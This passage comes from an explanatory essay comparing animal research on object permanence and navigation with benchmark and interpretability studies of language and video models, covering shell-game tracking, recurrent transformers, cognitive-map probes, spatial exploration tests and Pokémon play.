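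This nesting is a problem for a language model that answers without writing out its reasoning. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. A layer processes all the video frames together, so it can't use its result for one frame when it processes the next. Only the layers above can use that result. If the network combines the swaps one at a time, each swap uses up part of the stack, and a long enough game needs more layers than the network has. Written reasoning removes this limit, because the model can use the whole stack again each time it writes down the ball's new position.

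A network could use fewer layers by combining swaps. It could combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, do the same with 3 and 4, and then combine the two results. Four swaps would take two rounds, 16 would take four, and 50 would take six. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, but slowly.

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, prove that if a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is true, no fixed-depth transformer can track five or more identical objects through videos of every length without intermediate steps. The proof doesn't cover the usual game with three cups, where shortcuts may exist, and it certainly doesn't rule out success at five swaps. Whether a model fails that game depends on what it has learned.

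### How language models play the shell game

Liu and Lee first checked the cup games in the Perception Test, an existing collection of real videos. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had answered 80% of them correctly, but some of the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a single frame could reveal the answer. On the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, Gemini scored 31%. As with Farrer's chimpanzees, the high score came from problems that didn't require the ability being tested.

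Their own test, VET-Bench, consists of computer-generated videos of cup and card games, with five swaps in about 12 seconds. No single frame shows where the target is or which objects are changing places. All the existing models they tried in early 2026 scored near chance. Most were almost perfect when there were no swaps, but this is weak evidence of object permanence because the ball stays where the opening frames show it. A single swap cut their scores sharply. Gemini still did poorly when it reasoned in writing, giving coherent accounts of swaps that had never happened.

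Misreading the video is only part of the difficulty. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) replaced motion with a list of ten swaps, given as text such as "1 swap 2" or as still pictures. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning scored near chance, even when the swaps were in text. When they wrote out their reasoning, GPT-4.1 got 99.8% of the text games right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got all of them right.

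The task was harder with pictures. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified every individual swap picture correctly but scored only 37% on whole games, even with written reasoning. It scored 98% when it first turned all the pictures into text and then tracked the ball, so it could do both parts of the task but failed to combine them without this step. The later models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 100% and 99% from the pictures without this help.

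Training can produce a narrower skill than the score suggests. Cohen and Mooney used reinforcement learning to teach the game to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Training on text games raised its text score from 38% to 92% but left it near chance on pictures. Training on pictures brought its picture score to 90% but barely changed its text score. The skill did not transfer between the two versions, even though their rules were identical.

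The most recent comparison, *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), tested current models on both benchmarks and on longer games of the same kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Video, 5 swaps | Pictures, 10 swaps | Video, 16 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 36.4 | 42 | 32 |
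| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, written reasoning | 96 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, written reasoning | 84 | 99 | 78 | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game, direct answer | 100 | 91.6 | 37 | 38 |
| The same model with recurrence, direct answer | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answer directly, their answers are close to guesses at every length. GPT-6 Sol succeeds when it can reason in writing, so it lacks the ability to do the task without written reasoning. It uses about 600 tokens of this reasoning per short video.

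Claude Opus 5.5 does very well on short games, including 100% on the card version, but falls to chance on long ones. Small independent errors can't easily explain this. If its 96% accuracy over five swaps reflected a steady error rate, it would get about 88% of 16-swap games right (0.96^(16/5)), but it got 34%. The short test had only 50 videos, but the resulting uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap. Something about long games makes the model fail, perhaps misread swaps, a lost place in the sequence or an incomplete list of steps. The same calculation predicts about 57% for GPT-6 Sol, which scored 78%. So Opus 5.5 lacks the ability in the sense that it fails on longer games, which is largely untrue of GPT-6 Sol.

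*Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger result. GPT-6.1 with written reasoning got every VET-Bench game right, and 92.5% of 107 real cup games from the Perception Test. It could conceivably have memorised answers from the real videos, so the experimenters flipped the videos left to right, and it still got 91.3%.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, did far worse. Models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench, and versions that reason in writing did no better. Liu and Lee had trained one open model, Molmo2, to write out the target's coordinates every half second before answering, which raised its score from chance to 91% on their benchmark. But Yang and colleagues found that this trained model scored only 33% on the real games.

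A tool helps these models more. Yang and colleagues combined open models with SAM2.1, a separate program that tracks objects through a video. The language model identifies which numbered cup covers the ball just after someone hides it, the tracker follows that cup, and the language model answers from a written summary of where the cup ended up. Two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL solved all the VET-Bench games this way, and the larger one rose from 35.5% to 52.3% on the real games. This competence belongs to the language model and tracker together, and it is fragile. When the smaller model received the same correct summary together with the video, its score on the cup games fell from 100% to 38%, apparently because it relied on its own misreading of the video instead of the summary. The tracker reduced GPT-6.1's score on the real games from 92.5% to 71%.

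Liu and Lee, citing Jaakkola's review, describe games like these as often effortless for people and even for some animals. The review is a poor basis for contrasting animals with language models, since Jaakkola accepted only that great apes can track invisible displacement. Most of the animal tests also involve just one or two movements, while GPT-6 Sol can follow 16 swaps. The real difference from today's leading models is that the animals track the object without writing anything down.

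### A model that carries its own result forward

Ye and colleagues tested the fixed-depth explanation by changing the network. They trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the same kinds of game: an ordinary version and a recurrent one. Attention layers combine information from different parts of the input. In the ordinary version, an attention layer's stored record of a frame comes from the layer's input, while in the recurrent version it comes from the layer's output. The recurrent layer can therefore use what it worked out about one group of frames when it processes the next, so the number of possible updates grows with the length of the video instead of being limited by the number of layers.

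Both versions learned the short games, but only the recurrent one could play much longer games than it had practised. After training on picture games with at most 30 swaps, it got 99% right at 50 swaps and 84% at 100. It also worked with five cups and up to three balls.

The experimenters then probed each layer of both networks for the ball's position. In the ordinary version, the position first became readable about one attention layer higher for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps there were no layers left. In the recurrent version, it was readable after the fourth attention layer throughout 100-swap games. This fits the explanation that the ordinary network runs out of layers. It also suggests that this network had not learned to combine swaps in pairs, which would have let it track many more of them.

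Another experiment shows that the recurrent network uses what it stores. Midway through one game, Ye and colleagues replaced the network's stored record with the record from a different game. In 98% of cases, the network's later answers switched to those for the other game.

This is good evidence of state tracking but weaker evidence of object permanence in general. The training videos came from the same generators as the test videos, and the model had to name the ball's position after every group of frames. Without those intermediate labels, it stayed at chance. The lack of such labels may also explain some earlier failures. Liu and Lee trained a small model on 500 videos with only the final answers, and it learned nothing useful. With labels at each step, the ordinary version here learned five-swap games perfectly.

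Recurrence can also lower performance. After further training on the Perception Test, the recurrent version scored 1.8 percentage points below the ordinary one overall. It was better at judging the state of things after an action but 7.7 points worse at recalling the order of events. A record that the network keeps updating is more useful for tracking where the ball is now than for recalling where it was before.

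### Objects that disappear from generated video

Some newer AI systems produce or predict video rather than text. They are not language models, but developers hope to use them as world models for robots and other agents. Researchers can test them for object permanence without asking them questions.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 360 clips for *Memobench* in which something changes while it is off camera, such as powder pouring into a container. A video generator receives the first frame and a description, and has to show the object in its updated state when the camera returns. None of the ten generators they tested did this reliably. The test is easier if a generator hardly moves the camera, because the object then never leaves the picture.

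For part of the scoring, a multimodal model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered yes-or-no questions about the videos. It agreed with people 93% of the time, but that check used genuine videos, where the objects behave normally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided such judges in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* because earlier studies had found them unreliable about this kind of physical event. Their test includes scenes in which two marked boxes close over different objects, trade places and reopen, and each object should still be in its own box. Twenty people compared videos from 14 systems without knowing which system had made them. A model the team had trained on its own scenes came first among the four systems that continue an existing video, and third overall. The ranking shows that the training helped relative to rival systems, but it doesn't measure how often any of them kept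 each object in the right box.

### A hidden ball inside a video model

When an object vanishes from a generated video, the system may have lost track of it or may only have drawn the scene badly. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked inside V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, to tell these possibilities apart. The model's encoder converts the visible parts of a clip into lists of numbers, and its predictor estimates the numbers for the hidden parts.

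The test, called a belief probe, uses pairs of simple animated clips. A ball moves along a row, and at some point the experimenters hide the strip ahead of it from the encoder. In one clip the ball continues through the hidden strip, and in the other it ceases to exist. The clips are identical outside the strip. The predictor fills in the strip, and the experimenters check whether the result is closer to the encoder's numbers for the clip with the ball or for the one without. In a control condition, there is never a ball.

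At the moment of hiding, one of the larger versions of V-JEPA 2 favoured the clip with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes. At the next time step, 0.27 seconds later, it did so in none. Over the same step, the largest version fell from 98% to 17%. Results were better when the ball had stopped moving, but from about half a second onwards the first version favoured the ball's presence in only 41% of scenes on average, whereas copying the last visible view would have given 97%.

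The encoder represented much more information than the predictor used. When a ball went into a closed box, a probe on the encoder's representation of the box detected the ball with 91–100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. When the experimenters applied the same probe to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second.

The encoder's success is less like memory than it sounds, because the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball enters the box. The predictor does not lose the ball completely. A probe trained specifically to find the faint trace of the ball in its output succeeds almost every time. The result also depends on how much of the picture is hidden. V-JEPA 2 learned from clips with about 90% of the picture hidden. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much of the surroundings, one version retained the moving ball for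 1.1 seconds, apparently because it had fewer visible neighbouring areas to copy from and made more use of earlier frames.

To test how easily the failure could be fixed, the experimenters gave the predictor 3,000 further training steps, a small amount, on animated scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. It then predicted the ball in every scene after delays of up to 2.9 seconds, and never predicted one in the control conditions. It also did well when the background came from natural video. But the training taught it something cruder than an understanding of hidden objects. When later frames of the original strip test showed that the ball was gone, the predictor often still filled in the ball in the gap before those frames.

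Controls were as important here as they had been for dogs. NVIDIA's Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a video, seemed to keep track of a ball carried inside a moving box. It predicted a ball when the box opened, but not when the box had always been empty. Xie and Alanwar then added a condition in which the ball left the picture just as the box closed, and Cosmos predicted a ball in the box at least as strongly. Its predictions therefore reflected the ball's earlier appearance in the video, not its location in the box. Cosmos did pass this control when the box stayed still.

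These results come from simple animations and a few models, so they don't show what newer video models would do with real scenes. But they illustrate how misleading an ordinary benchmark can be. IntPhys-2019 presents possible and impossible videos in pairs, and a model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. The training with boxes raised the V-JEPA 2 score from 84.2% to 93.3%, which looks like a gain in object permanence. But the same training without the part about boxes gave 94.3%, and that predictor still lost track of a ball in a closed box. Training on scenes in which nothing moved gave 93.8%. Even training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame gave 88.7%, although only the background persisted.

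Xie and Alanwar also saw the opposite with a version they trained on videos of real hands closing over a coin. Tested on about a dozen new examples, it usually distinguished hands that still held the coin from hands that no longer did. But its benchmark scores in two training runs were 27% and 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would have rejected it.

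## Navigation and cognitive maps

An animal that goes out for food has to keep track of its own position, whereas a player in the shell game sits still and tracks the ball. The nest soon drops out of sight, and the animal has to get back to it from a place it may never have visited.

Animals can navigate in several ways. In path integration, an animal keeps a running estimate of its direction and distance from a starting point by summing its own movements. In route following, it repeats a learned sequence of places and turns, such as turning left at a rock and continuing to a bush. In landmark use, it steers by something recognisable near the goal. A cognitive map is a representation of how places relate to each other, which lets the animal take routes it has never travelled or infer spatial relations it has never experienced.

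On an ordinary trip, all four could bring an animal home by the same path. To tell them apart, experimenters disrupt the trip, for example by carrying the animal somewhere else or blocking its usual route.

| The animal relies on | Carried to another place it knows | Usual way blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Path integration | Heads in the direction that was right before the move, and ends up in the wrong place | Walks round the obstacle and still heads for the goal |
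| Route following | Finds home only if it comes across its route | Searches for a familiar stretch |
| Landmark use | Finds home if it can see a landmark near it | Heads for the landmark if it is still in view |
| Cognitive map | Sets off directly for home, even with no landmark near home in view | Takes the best remaining way, including one it has never used |

Many animals combine these methods, so a good test removes or falsifies one source of information at a time.

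### How a desert ant gets home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* look for dead insects on ground with few landmarks. An ant wanders until it finds an insect, then runs home in a nearly straight line. Suppose it has gone 30 m east and then 40 m north. Home is 30 m west and 40 m south, so the direct route back is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m, about 37° west of due south.

A winding trip works the same way. If step *i* has length *d*ᵢ and compass heading *θ*ᵢ, measured clockwise from north, the ant ends up Σ *d*ᵢ sin *θ*ᵢ east of its nest and Σ *d*ᵢ cos *θ*ᵢ north of it. The way home is the same vector reversed. The ant needs to remember only these two running totals, which it updates with each step, rather than the whole trip.

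If an experimenter picks up the ant and puts it down 100 m farther east, its totals stay the same because it took no steps. It runs 50 m south-west and starts searching 100 m east of its nest. Rüdiger Wehner and colleagues saw this in many displacement experiments. When they moved an ant that had just got home, its totals were close to zero, and it searched around the release point without heading anywhere.

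In 2006 Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf found out how the ants measure distance. They let ants walk 10 m to food, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about 15 m before they began to search, and those with shortened legs went about 6 m. Ants that walked both ways on altered legs stopped at about the right distance. The ants seem to have something like a step counter, along with a compass based on the sky.

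An ant that arrives home could have used any of the four methods, but only path integration predicts exactly where a displaced ant will mistakenly look for its nest. In the 1930s, Niko Tinbergen used the same logic to show that digger wasps use landmarks. He put a ring of pine cones around a wasp's burrow and moved the ring while the wasp was away. When the wasp came back, it flew to the middle of the ring instead of to its burrow.

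### Tolman's rats and Bennett's objection

In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn the layout of a maze, not just a chain of rewarded turns. In one experiment, rats explored a maze for ten days without finding any food. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there every day. They must have learned something about the maze before they were rewarded.

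Another experiment tested whether rats could take a shortcut. Rats first learned a roundabout path to a food box. Tolman and colleagues then blocked this path and opened 18 new ones that fanned out from the start. The most popular path, taken by 36% of the rats, led almost exactly to where the entrance of the box had been. But a lamp had stood near the goal, and the rats may simply have headed for it.

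Brain recordings later gave further support to the idea of a map. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky described place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each become active when the rat is in a particular place. In 2005 Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in a neighbouring region, each of which is active at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Both discoveries are strong evidence that a rat's brain represents where the rat is. Behavioural experiments are needed to test whether the rat can use this information to plan a route it has never taken.

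In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett reviewed the behavioural evidence in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?* and concluded that nobody had conclusively shown that any animal has one. The standard evidence was an animal taking a new shortcut, and Bennett listed three simpler explanations for it. The animal may have used the path before without the experimenter knowing. It may have worked out the direction by path integration, as the ant does. Or it may have recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and moved towards it. This list became a useful set of control conditions, though Bennett's recommendation that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map" seems too strong.

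### Honeybees and fruit bats

One of these controls changed the result in experiments on honeybees. In 1986 James Gould caught bees as they left the hive for a feeding place they knew, and released them somewhere else. The bees flew straight towards the feeding place, apparently by a route they had never used. Fred Dyer repeated the experiment in 1991 with a release site in a quarry, where the bees couldn't see the landmarks around the feeding place. These bees flew off in the compass direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeding place. So Gould's bees may have been steering by those landmarks.

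Randolf Menzel and colleagues then tracked displaced bees by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have been right if they had not been moved, then searched, and finally flew straight home from places where no landmark marked the hive. In 2014 the same group used an anaesthetic to shift the bees' internal clocks. Bees need to know the time of day to use the sun as a compass, so the shifted bees first flew the wrong way, but they then got home about as well as other bees. Critics replied that a bee could still compare the skyline in front of it with the one it remembered from the hive. The dispute is now mostly about whether that is enough to explain the results.

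The best evidence for a map comes from two 2020 studies of wild Egyptian fruit bats. Toledo and colleagues tracked 172 bats in northern Israel over four years and mapped the fruit trees in the area. The bats made long, straight flights to particular trees, often took shortcuts between them, and rarely searched at random. The researchers also moved some bats to other locations before releasing them, because a bat relying on path integration should then go wrong, as a displaced ant does. They tested other explanations using simulations and statistical analyses of the tracks, and none fitted.

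Even four years of tracking can't rule out that a bat had flown a "new" path before the tracking began. Harten and colleagues solved this problem by tracking young bats from their first flight outdoors through their first months. Their records showed that the bats took shortcuts they had never flown before.

Landmarks are harder to rule out, because a bat high in the air can see a long way. In an earlier study by Tsoar and colleagues, bats released deep inside a desert crater flew about as if lost, while bats released from the high ground at its edge did not. So the bats probably work out their position from distant landmarks. A bat that can do this and then fly to a tree it can't see has a cognitive map by the definition used here. The evidence for such a map is good in this species and weaker in bees. Ants' journeys on open ground can be explained without one.

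### Early tests of language models

The word "map" can mean two things. One is a map of relations, such as an underground railway diagram, which shows which stations connect but often distorts the distances between them. This is enough for planning a train journey. The other is a map with distances and directions, which a person needs to walk from one station to another across a park. The bats' shortcuts over unfamiliar ground require the second type, while many of the tests given to language models require only a map of relations.

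CogEval (2023), by Momennejad and colleagues, described sets of connected rooms or people in words and asked eight models of the time, including GPT-4, to find routes through them. The models solved some simple layouts. On others, they invented connections or gave routes that looped.

The SPACE benchmark (2024), by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, also tested models on distances and directions. Models received a record of a walk through an environment, as images or text, and had to complete tasks such as estimating the direction of a landmark or finding a shortcut. The leading models of 2024 scored near chance on several tests based on animal research.

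Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Their directions almost always followed real streets, so the networks appeared to have learned the map. But when the experimenters forced an unplanned legal turn on about 1% of steps, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The street map implied by its output included streets that don't exist. A network trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on efficient ones. The group found the same pattern with Othello.

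These results come from old or specially trained systems, so they don't show what current models can do. But they raise the question of how training affects the map a network learns.

### Wandering and shortest paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied this question with small networks of the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Each training text described a walk on a grid of 16 places, with a two-letter name for each place and a compass word for each move, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names changed from one grid to the next, so a network had to work out the layout from the walk instead of memorising a particular grid.

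The wandering network learned to predict the next move and place in random walks of 120 steps. The shortest-path network read a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once, then had to write the shortest path between two of them. Each became very good at its own task. On larger grids of 25 places, the wandering network still got 98.3% of its next steps right. The shortest-path network was right on only 3.6% of paths from one edge of these grids to the other. It also failed completely whenever the walk it read was longer or shorter than those in training.

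By the eighth of the wandering network's 12 layers, the experimenters could read each place's grid coordinates from the network's internal activity. To test whether the network used this information, they erased the activity at all the earlier compass words and asked it to complete a loop of up to 12 moves. When they erased the activity in the early layers, the network nearly always failed. From the eighth layer onwards, erasing it made no difference, because the network had already combined the moves into a position.

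The shortest-path network depended on the compass words through all 12 layers, which Baumgartner and colleagues interpret as path integration without a stable map.

The wandering network didn't always use its map either. When it had read only two or three steps, it tended to reverse its last move, which is always legal. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 71% at about 11 steps, when reversing was no longer its main method but it had not yet read enough steps to map the layout. After 30 steps, its accuracy was above 96% again.

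The experiment doesn't quite show that exploration produces maps and pursuing goals doesn't. Baumgartner and colleagues trained the shortest-path network further by having it read random walks of 10 to 50 steps. It then did better on unfamiliar grids but depended on the compass words as much as before, so reading exploratory walks was not enough to produce a map. The wandering network also had to predict each step of the walk during training, while the others got feedback only on the path they wrote at the end. That difference may matter as much as the kind of walk. The grids also had only 16 places, so the results may not hold for larger environments.

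### Why adding up moves is easier than tracking cups

The limit that makes long shell games hard for a language model need not apply to path integration. Unlike cup swaps, compass moves lead to the same place in any order (30 m east then 40 m north, or 40 m north then 30 m east), so a network can add many of them at once.

Directions such as "turn left, go forward 10 m" are a little harder, because the effect of going forward depends on the turns before it. A network can still work out the position with two rounds of addition, first summing the turns to get the heading at every step, then summing the steps along those headings.

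Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, argue that ordinary transformers lack a built-in way to track location from a series of moves. A transformer labels each token with its position in the text. If the text describes a walk that circles back to a tree, the two sightings of the tree might be 500 tokens apart, and the labels record that distance even though the walker is back in the same place. In a MapFormer, the labels depend on what the tokens mean. A token for a move shifts the position by a learned amount, a token for an observation leaves it unchanged, and the network adds up all the shifts in parallel. Moving up, right, right and down therefore gives the same position as moving right twice.

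Rambaud and colleagues report almost perfect results on cases unlike those in training. Standard designs failed on the same cases. Baumgartner's wandering network shows that an ordinary transformer can learn something similar without the special labels, at least in a small world and with suitable training.

### Transplants in a family tree

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) looked for maps in 11 open general-purpose models from three families, ranging from 600 million to 70 billion weights. Each model read two facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and then answered a question about an unstated relation, such as Carol's relation to Alice. Other versions involved ages, biological networks and groups of equivalent things. In most versions, only models with more than about 10 billion weights answered reliably. These models did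 as well with random three-letter names as with real ones, so they weren't relying on what they had read about people with those names.

To find out how the models stored the facts, Qin and colleagues copied internal activity from one text into another. A model produces this activity at every word it reads and can consult it later. The researchers recorded the activity for the Alice text and for a second text, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at "Eve", then asked who Eve's mother was.

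If the model stores a relation as a label attached to a name, "Eve" should bring the label "has mother Daisy" with it, and the answer should be Daisy. If the model stores the family's structure separately and attaches names to places in it, Eve should take Beth's place, and the answer should be Alice. The models answered Alice. Eve had taken Beth's place in the rest of the tree too, since the models treated Carol as Eve's daughter even though the transplant hadn't changed the later sentence about Beth and Carol.

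This is a map of relations in a fairly strong sense, since its structure is separate from the names. Qin and colleagues could make two people exchange places by adding a pattern of activity to one name and subtracting it from the other. They had calculated that pattern from a text about different people.

A further transplant tested whether the model gives each person a position in the map, like a place with coordinates, or stores only the separate links. The first text again described Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol. The second text was "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. Both texts use the same words about Beth and Carol, but the model's activity at those words should differ if it works out positions as it reads.

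The experimenters moved the model's activity for the second half of the sister text into the granddaughter text. If that activity encodes Carol's position, the model should call her Alice's sister. If it encodes only the link between Beth and Carol, the model should combine that link with the granddaughter text's link between Alice and Beth, and call Carol Alice's granddaughter.

The models mostly gave the granddaughter's answer. They had stored two links and combined them only when a question required it. Some answers, however, moved towards "sister" and sometimes matched it closely. This was clearest in the family-tree version itself, so the models sometimes do work out a position in advance. Qin and colleagues don't know why this happens for some questions and not others.

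The ant combines its movements as it goes and keeps only the total, whereas these models mostly keep a record of the separate facts and work out the total afterwards. Both methods give the right answer as long as the record is available and there isn't too much to combine.

None of the experiment's tasks involved distances or directions, so it doesn't show how models handle them. The tasks also used only two links at a time, and the models answered without written reasoning. Storing links is a sensible method for a family of three. The wandering network had to make many predictions about the same grid, so coordinates would have been more useful.

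### Exploring rooms

Several benchmarks from 2026 let models choose where to move and look. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put models in three connected rooms containing 12 objects. A model could turn, look and go to any object it saw, and it decided when to stop. It then answered questions about routes and the overall layout. Some versions described each view in words and others showed a picture.

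Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the test, scored 81.5% with words and 57.3% with pictures. Three people, who did only a few of the scenes, scored 96% with pictures. Poor exploration caused some of the models' errors. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received the record of a simple program's exploration instead of exploring for itself, its score with pictures rose from 46% to 57%. The program explored in about nine steps, while the models took at least 14.

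Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to write out a map after every step. When given pictures, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro usually marked the direction they were facing correctly (93% and 99%) but were less accurate about their own position (65% and 74%). They often placed an object correctly at first, then moved it to the wrong place on a later map. When the experimenters secretly turned some objects and let the models look again, GPT-5.2 still gave the old direction 69% of the time.

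Both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly when given the true map, so they could use a map but had trouble making one. But writing out their own map before answering made their scores slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a better internal map than the one they write down. The models may instead have had no complete map and gone back to the record of their observations for each question, as the models in the family-tree experiment mostly did.

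More recent models do much better. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in November 2026 on photographs from 72 real indoor scenes. Each model started with one view, could make up to 40 moves, and then answered questions such as how far apart two objects were or what direction an object was from the starting point. It could see only the first picture and the eight most recent ones.

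The experimenters compared each model's own exploration with two alternatives, in which the same model received pictures from either a random walk of 40 steps or the shortest route that showed everything it needed. The table gives overall scores out of 100.

| Model | Own exploration | Random walk, all pictures kept | Random walk, recent pictures only | Ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 85.6 |
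| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 61.8 | 43.2 | 89.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 75.3 |

People who saw the pictures from the ideal route scored 82.5, so the best models are now at about human level when someone else has collected the evidence. The models also explore clearly better than chance. With the same limit on pictures, Opus 5.5 beat the random walk by 12 points and GPT-6.1 Sol by 26, but most of that advantage disappeared when the random walk kept all its pictures.

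The models therefore found the evidence and then lost some of it, most clearly in the case of GPT-6.1 Terra. It scored 0.78 out of 1 on questions whose evidence was still in view and 0.26 when the relevant pictures had gone. When Liu and colleagues asked it for a map, it correctly placed 91% of the objects it had seen in the pictures still available, but only 15% of the others. It usually declined to answer rather than answering wrongly, so it seems to have detected that the information was missing. One would expect these results from a system that works out spatial relations from its record when asked. Opus 5.5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.83, so it must have kept the information in some other form, perhaps in its own written remarks.

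None of this tests path integration. After every move, the software told the model how far it had gone and its total displacement from the start, which an ant has to track for itself. To test path integration, an experimenter would have to withhold this information and limit the visual cues, or move the agent without telling it and see where it went next.

### Finding the way through Minecraft cities

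*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested navigation over longer distances, using volunteer-built Minecraft copies of 30 real places, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. An agent had to visit two to 12 named locations in order, finding its way through doors and up stairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%. The best open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%.

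The agents had considerable help from a map they could open, which showed the explored area from above and marked the destinations. A marker also appeared in the ordinary view when a destination was within 32 blocks. Cao and colleagues didn't test any model without the map, so the scores don't show how much of the success depended on it.

The study tested how more help affected two open models. A constant display of position and direction, a small local map and markers visible at any distance raised DeepSeek's success rate by 6.1 percentage points and GLM-5.3-Flash's by 4.0. A green trail along the ground, with arrows showing the way, did not help, and DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 points. These weaker models apparently had difficulty both knowing which way to go and turning that knowledge into movement.

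The strong agents handled detours better than the weak ones. In the copy of the White House, DeepSeek and Astra came through the same doorway and found the passage ahead blocked. DeepSeek went back and forth between the nearby rooms for 143 minutes until it ran out of steps. Astra looked around, went back to another door and reached the right bedroom in 2.4 minutes. This is more flexible than anything the taxi network did, but Astra found a way round by exploring, whereas an animal with a map of the building would already have known one.

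### Pokémon, with and without a guide

Pokémon games have become a popular informal test because they take tens of hours and involve navigating towns, caves and buildings. In 2025 Anthropic broadcast Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red, a game the model never finished. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, the model needed an overlay to make sense of the screen and had to work out its position again after every move.

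Success in these games depends heavily on the surrounding software. This is the main point of *Research Notes*, by an anonymous researcher who ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the same game. A later Claude model finally finished Pokémon Red in 2026. *On getting unstuck*, a forum post, attributes this to gradual improvements in memory and spatial reasoning, together with tools such as saved screenshots.

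In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished another game in the series, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone. It had no map, navigation aid or extra information about the state of the game. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts or steps it took.

The blogger Qingze Hu (2026) repeated the first part of that run in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Of the nine public programs Hu examined for connecting language models to Pokémon, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Several of the others read the player's exact coordinates from the game's memory, so the model did not have to do path integration. Hu's own program gave the model one screenshot per turn and the model's own notes. Fable 5 won its first badge, an early milestone, after 1,785 turns.

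Hu then read the model's reasoning. Fable 5 had written down a parcel errand 141 turns before the game mentioned it, despite instructions not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. FireRed is more than 20 years old, and guides to it are widely available online. The model was partly following a route it had read about. Bennett's first objection to animal shortcuts applies here too, because the path may not have been new.

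Harten and colleagues dealt with that objection by tracking bats from their first flight. For a language model, the closest equivalent is to test it on a game released too late to be in its training data. *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) describes Hu's attempt to do this with a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026. In 2,000 turns, Fable 5 made as much progress as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes. The same number of turns in FireRed had covered two and a half to three hours of human play.

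The model also got lost in the new game. On turn 456 it stood in front of a building that it identified as probably a Pokémon Center, and walked on. More than 1,100 turns later, a character sent it to the Pokémon Center. It wrote this in its notes but went back to its starting base, and it was still guessing where the town might be when the run ended. It had kept notes throughout, including a section it invented called MAP, but the entries there mostly recorded which doors and corridors linked neighbouring places, and they didn't properly connect the Pokémon Center to any of those places.

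Notes can help models in some games. According to Anthropic, saved notes improved Fable 5's results in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved the earlier Claude Opus 4.8's. But notes don't guarantee that a model learns its way around. Epoch AI had three models from earlier in 2026 play Earthborne Rangers, an exploration card game, up to 30 times. The models had the rules and a map of the locations, and the experimenters encouraged them to take notes. Their scores didn't improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21.

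Hu ran this model only once on each Pokémon game, and the newer game begins in a much more confusing building, so the difference in progress may come partly from the games and not only from the missing guides. To test these explanations separately, Hu plans to rearrange the geography of FireRed while keeping its familiar appearance. A model that relies on remembered guides should then head straight for the old locations, much as a displaced ant runs to where its nest would have been.

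## Causal reasoning

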